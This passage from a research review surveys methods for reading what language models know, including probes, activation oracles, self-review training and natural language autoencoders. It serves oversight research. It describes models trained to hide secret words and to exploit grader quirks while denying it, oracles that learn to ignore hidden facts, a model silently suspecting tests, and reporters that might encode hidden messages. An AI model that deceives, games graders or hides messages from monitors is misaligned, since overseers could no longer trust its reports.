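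Getting models to report more of what they know has so far been hard. Choosing the answer with the highest internal score from the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. If the samples had always included the correct answer, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

Gekhman and colleagues' definition requires outperforming every possible external score, but they tested only three. Their classifier also learned from labeled examples, while the external scores did not. A classifier trained on all three external scores together would be a fairer comparison. The choice of training examples is less of a concern. The team paired the model's most likely answer, when it was correct, with a wrong answer sampled more randomly. This could teach a classifier to favor likely answers, but that would not help it find an answer the model never gives. The method also takes a lot of computation,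 which is why they tested only fairly small models, and it does not check whether a model knows related facts.

Some of the gap may come from caution. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the tokens Llama 3 8B ranked most likely when answering questions from DBpedia, a database of facts. The top token matched the correct answer 17.2% of the time, and one of the top five did 57.9% of the time. The second figure is inflated because three consecutive letters in common counted as a match. A better test used prompts that allowed the model to answer "unsure". Blocking that reply raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on the most popular entities from 11.2% to 23.0%. This fits Buckmann and colleagues' suggestion that discouraging false statements also discourages educated guesses, though many of the additional guesses must have been wrong.

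### Probing without trusted labels

A classifier like Gekhman and colleagues' needs examples with known answers, but often nobody has measured the most useful statistic. Buckmann and colleagues therefore tested whether a probe could work without any true values for its target.

The researchers first trained a probe, a small neural network, on the hidden states and true values for every statistic in a dataset except one, then used it to predict the remaining statistic. This would work if the hidden states represented "high" and "low" in the same way for rents, incomes and unemployment. The predictions usually ranked the entities less accurately than the model's own answers did. Training on the same statistic in other places, such as using British and European unemployment to predict American unemployment, was also worse than the model's answers on average. A probe's weights evidently do not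 transfer reliably from one statistic to another.

They then added the model's answers about the missing statistic to the training data, as if they were true. The network now almost always beat the answers it had learned from, with a rank correlation 7.2 percentage points higher on average. A linear model showed the same pattern but did slightly worse.

It may seem odd that a network can be more accurate than its labels. The model's answer for entity *i* can be written as

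$$\text{answer}_i = y_i + b(h_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $b(h_i)$ is an error that depends on something in the hidden state $h_i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error. Buckmann and colleagues trained the network only briefly, which makes it hard to memorize a separate error for each county. The random errors therefore largely cancel out, and the network learns the part of the answers that varies smoothly with the hidden state. That part includes *b*. If the model always guesses too low for counties with a famous university, the network will learn to do so too.

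The method is therefore promising where a model's answers are merely rough, such as when it gives the same round number for many counties. It helps much less with a human simulator, whose errors are systematic. The simulator's answer is that the diamond is safe every time the camera is hacked, and a network trained on those answers would learn the same mistake.

The network also had true values for the other statistics, and the experiment does not show how much those values contributed. Overseers might be in a similar position, with trusted answers to easy questions but only the model's answers to hard ones.

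### When does a successful probe show knowledge?

Critics commonly raise three objections to concluding that a model knows whatever a probe can decode: the probe may have learned the answer from its labels, the information may be only word association, or the model may be recalling an answer it read. Some of these objections matter more than others to someone who wants to oversee a model.

The most serious concern is that the labels determine what the probe measures, even though they usually don't supply the facts (a probe fitted to 25 counties can rank thousands of others). In the vault example, the same labels fit both "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there", and the hidden states may contain both. Testing on more cases that people can check will not show which one the probe found. Probes can also fail on kinds of cases they weren't fitted to, as they did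 for continents that Barenholtz left out and for invented cities that Park added to a trained model. A better test would use cases where the truth differs from what people usually believe, and where only the people running the test know the truth.

Word association is a weaker objection. If scattered associations reveal that a company is in trouble, an overseer will want to know, whether or not the model contains anything like an economic map. A static-vector baseline is still useful, because if it does as well as the probe, an overseer doesn't need the language model's hidden states. But associations reflect how people usually write about something, so a probe that rates politicians by the language around their names would misjudge one whose votes contradict their reputation. Much like a human simulator, it would fail in the cases where oversight is most valuable.

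Whether a model memorized a fact or inferred it hardly matters for oversight, since the model knows it either way. But the difference matters when researchers evaluate an elicitation method, because a method that extracts memorized facts may not extract conclusions the model reached itself, such as that someone has tampered with a camera.

Even when none of these objections applies, a model may not act on the information a probe decodes, so overseers also need interventions to test whether it does. A hidden state can also represent what several people believe along with what is true, which caused problems for the first attempts to find truth without labels.

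### Truth probes without labels

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a probe that learns from logical consistency alone. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". Exactly one of the two is true. They therefore looked for a probe whose outputs behave like probabilities of truth, by minimizing

$$\big[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big]^2 + \big[\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}\big]^2$$

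The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for giving both statements a probability of one half. The formula uses no human labels, but someone still has to work out which end of the probe's scale means "true", because swapping the ends leaves the formula unchanged.

The method seemed well suited to ELK because a probe trained without human answers might avoid copying human mistakes. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) credits it with helping to show that models can represent the truth internally even when their outputs are unreliable.

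Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that any yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the consistency condition, not just truth. One such property is whether a character named Alice would answer "yes". Let *f* be 1 if she would and 0 if she would not, and set $p(x^+) = f$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - f$. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the probe gets a perfect score even though it tracks only Alice's opinion.

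This also happened in practice when researchers added a character's opinion to the prompts. Unsupervised methods often found the opinion instead of the correct answer, and they could also pick out irrelevant words that the researchers had added at random. These methods tend to find whatever distinguishes the hidden states most clearly, which in the vault example could easily be what a human observer would believe.

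### Asking another model to read the hidden states

More recent methods replace the probe with a language model that describes hidden states in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Activation Oracles*. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. A researcher saves hidden states from that model, inserts them into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens, and asks a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Each saved vector *v* changes the oracle's own hidden state *h* at the placeholder to

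$$h' = h + \|h\| \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling gives the inserted vector the same length as the oracle's own. The oracle trained on about a million examples, in which it answered yes-or-no questions about texts, described instructions given to the model, or predicted the words before or after the saved tokens, a task that needs no labels.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles can reveal information that a model withholds. In one test, they used versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never seen hidden states from these altered models, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, a model followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with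 52%. In a third test, a model hid what it had learned about the user's gender. The oracle beat the earlier internal methods on all three tests, but on one, a method that used only the model's text did better.

*Building Better Activation Oracles (2026)* points out that an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the original text from the hidden states and answer from that. Its answers may then appear to reveal what the model represents when they only reflect the prompt. Testing the oracle on secrets that appear nowhere in the text reduces this problem, though a good hint in the text can still let it guess a secret word.

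Oracles can also learn not to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words. They then trained oracles on the hidden states of either the original model or one of the altered models. The table shows that, for models trained only on the word game, oracles trained on the original model read them better than oracles trained on altered models did.

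| The oracle trained on | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A probe could still decode the word inside an oracle that failed to name it, so the oracle had the information but didn't use it in its answer. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret word because the word left a trace in every training example but was almost never the right answer. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the word. Still, an auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model could teach the oracle to ignore what that model is hiding.

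The 94% is also much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues found with a similar game. Their altered models had learned the game alongside a lot of ordinary chat, which may have left a weaker trace of the word. An oracle's success on one hidden fact therefore doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

Dietz and colleagues train a model to review itself instead of training a separate reader. They add weights that are switched on only after the model responds, when it writes an honest review of its response. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to exploit made-up quirks of its graders, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. The reviews correctly identified whether a response exploited a quirk 96% of the time. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had never learned the quirks, was right 72% of the time from the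 responses alone. Much of the difference probably reflects knowledge that only the quirk-trained model had.

In the best version, the added weights processed the whole conversation again, so the hidden states it read were not exactly those that had produced the response. When the researchers left the original hidden states untouched, accuracy fell to 85–87%. The training reviews came from another AI model that judged the responses, so the method still relies on examples of misconduct that an outside judge can recognize.

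### Descriptions that can rebuild a hidden state

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) use no such labels. They train two language models together. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. The pair's score depends on how closely the rebuilt hidden state matches the original. The descriptions start out uninformative and improve as the score rises.

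According to the website Noqta, AI agents using these descriptions found a model's hidden motive in 12–15% of cases on an auditing benchmark, compared with under 3% without them. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also indicated that the model suspected a test but did not mention it. They did so in about 16% of tasks involving destructive code and 26% of coding benchmark prompts, but in under 1% of real conversations. No one can check these suspicions directly, but they were more common in tests than in ordinary use, as we would expect if the descriptions were accurate.

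A description scores well if it helps rebuild the hidden state, whether or not it is true or covers what an overseer needs to know. BestHub's *How Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Open the LLM Black Box* reports that the rebuilt hidden states capture 60–80% of the variance in the originals. A description could omit a fact that accounts for little of the variance, such as where a town lies within its country, and score almost as well. BestHub also reports that invented details become more common as training continues.

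Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed a similar idea, which was to reward a reporter when a second AI could use its answers to guess the prediction model's hidden state. The center objected that the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, using a code that the second AI understands and people do not. It could then earn a high score with answers that look ordinary but are not honest. BestHub lists such codes among the known risks of natural language autoencoders and says that the researchers monitor for them.
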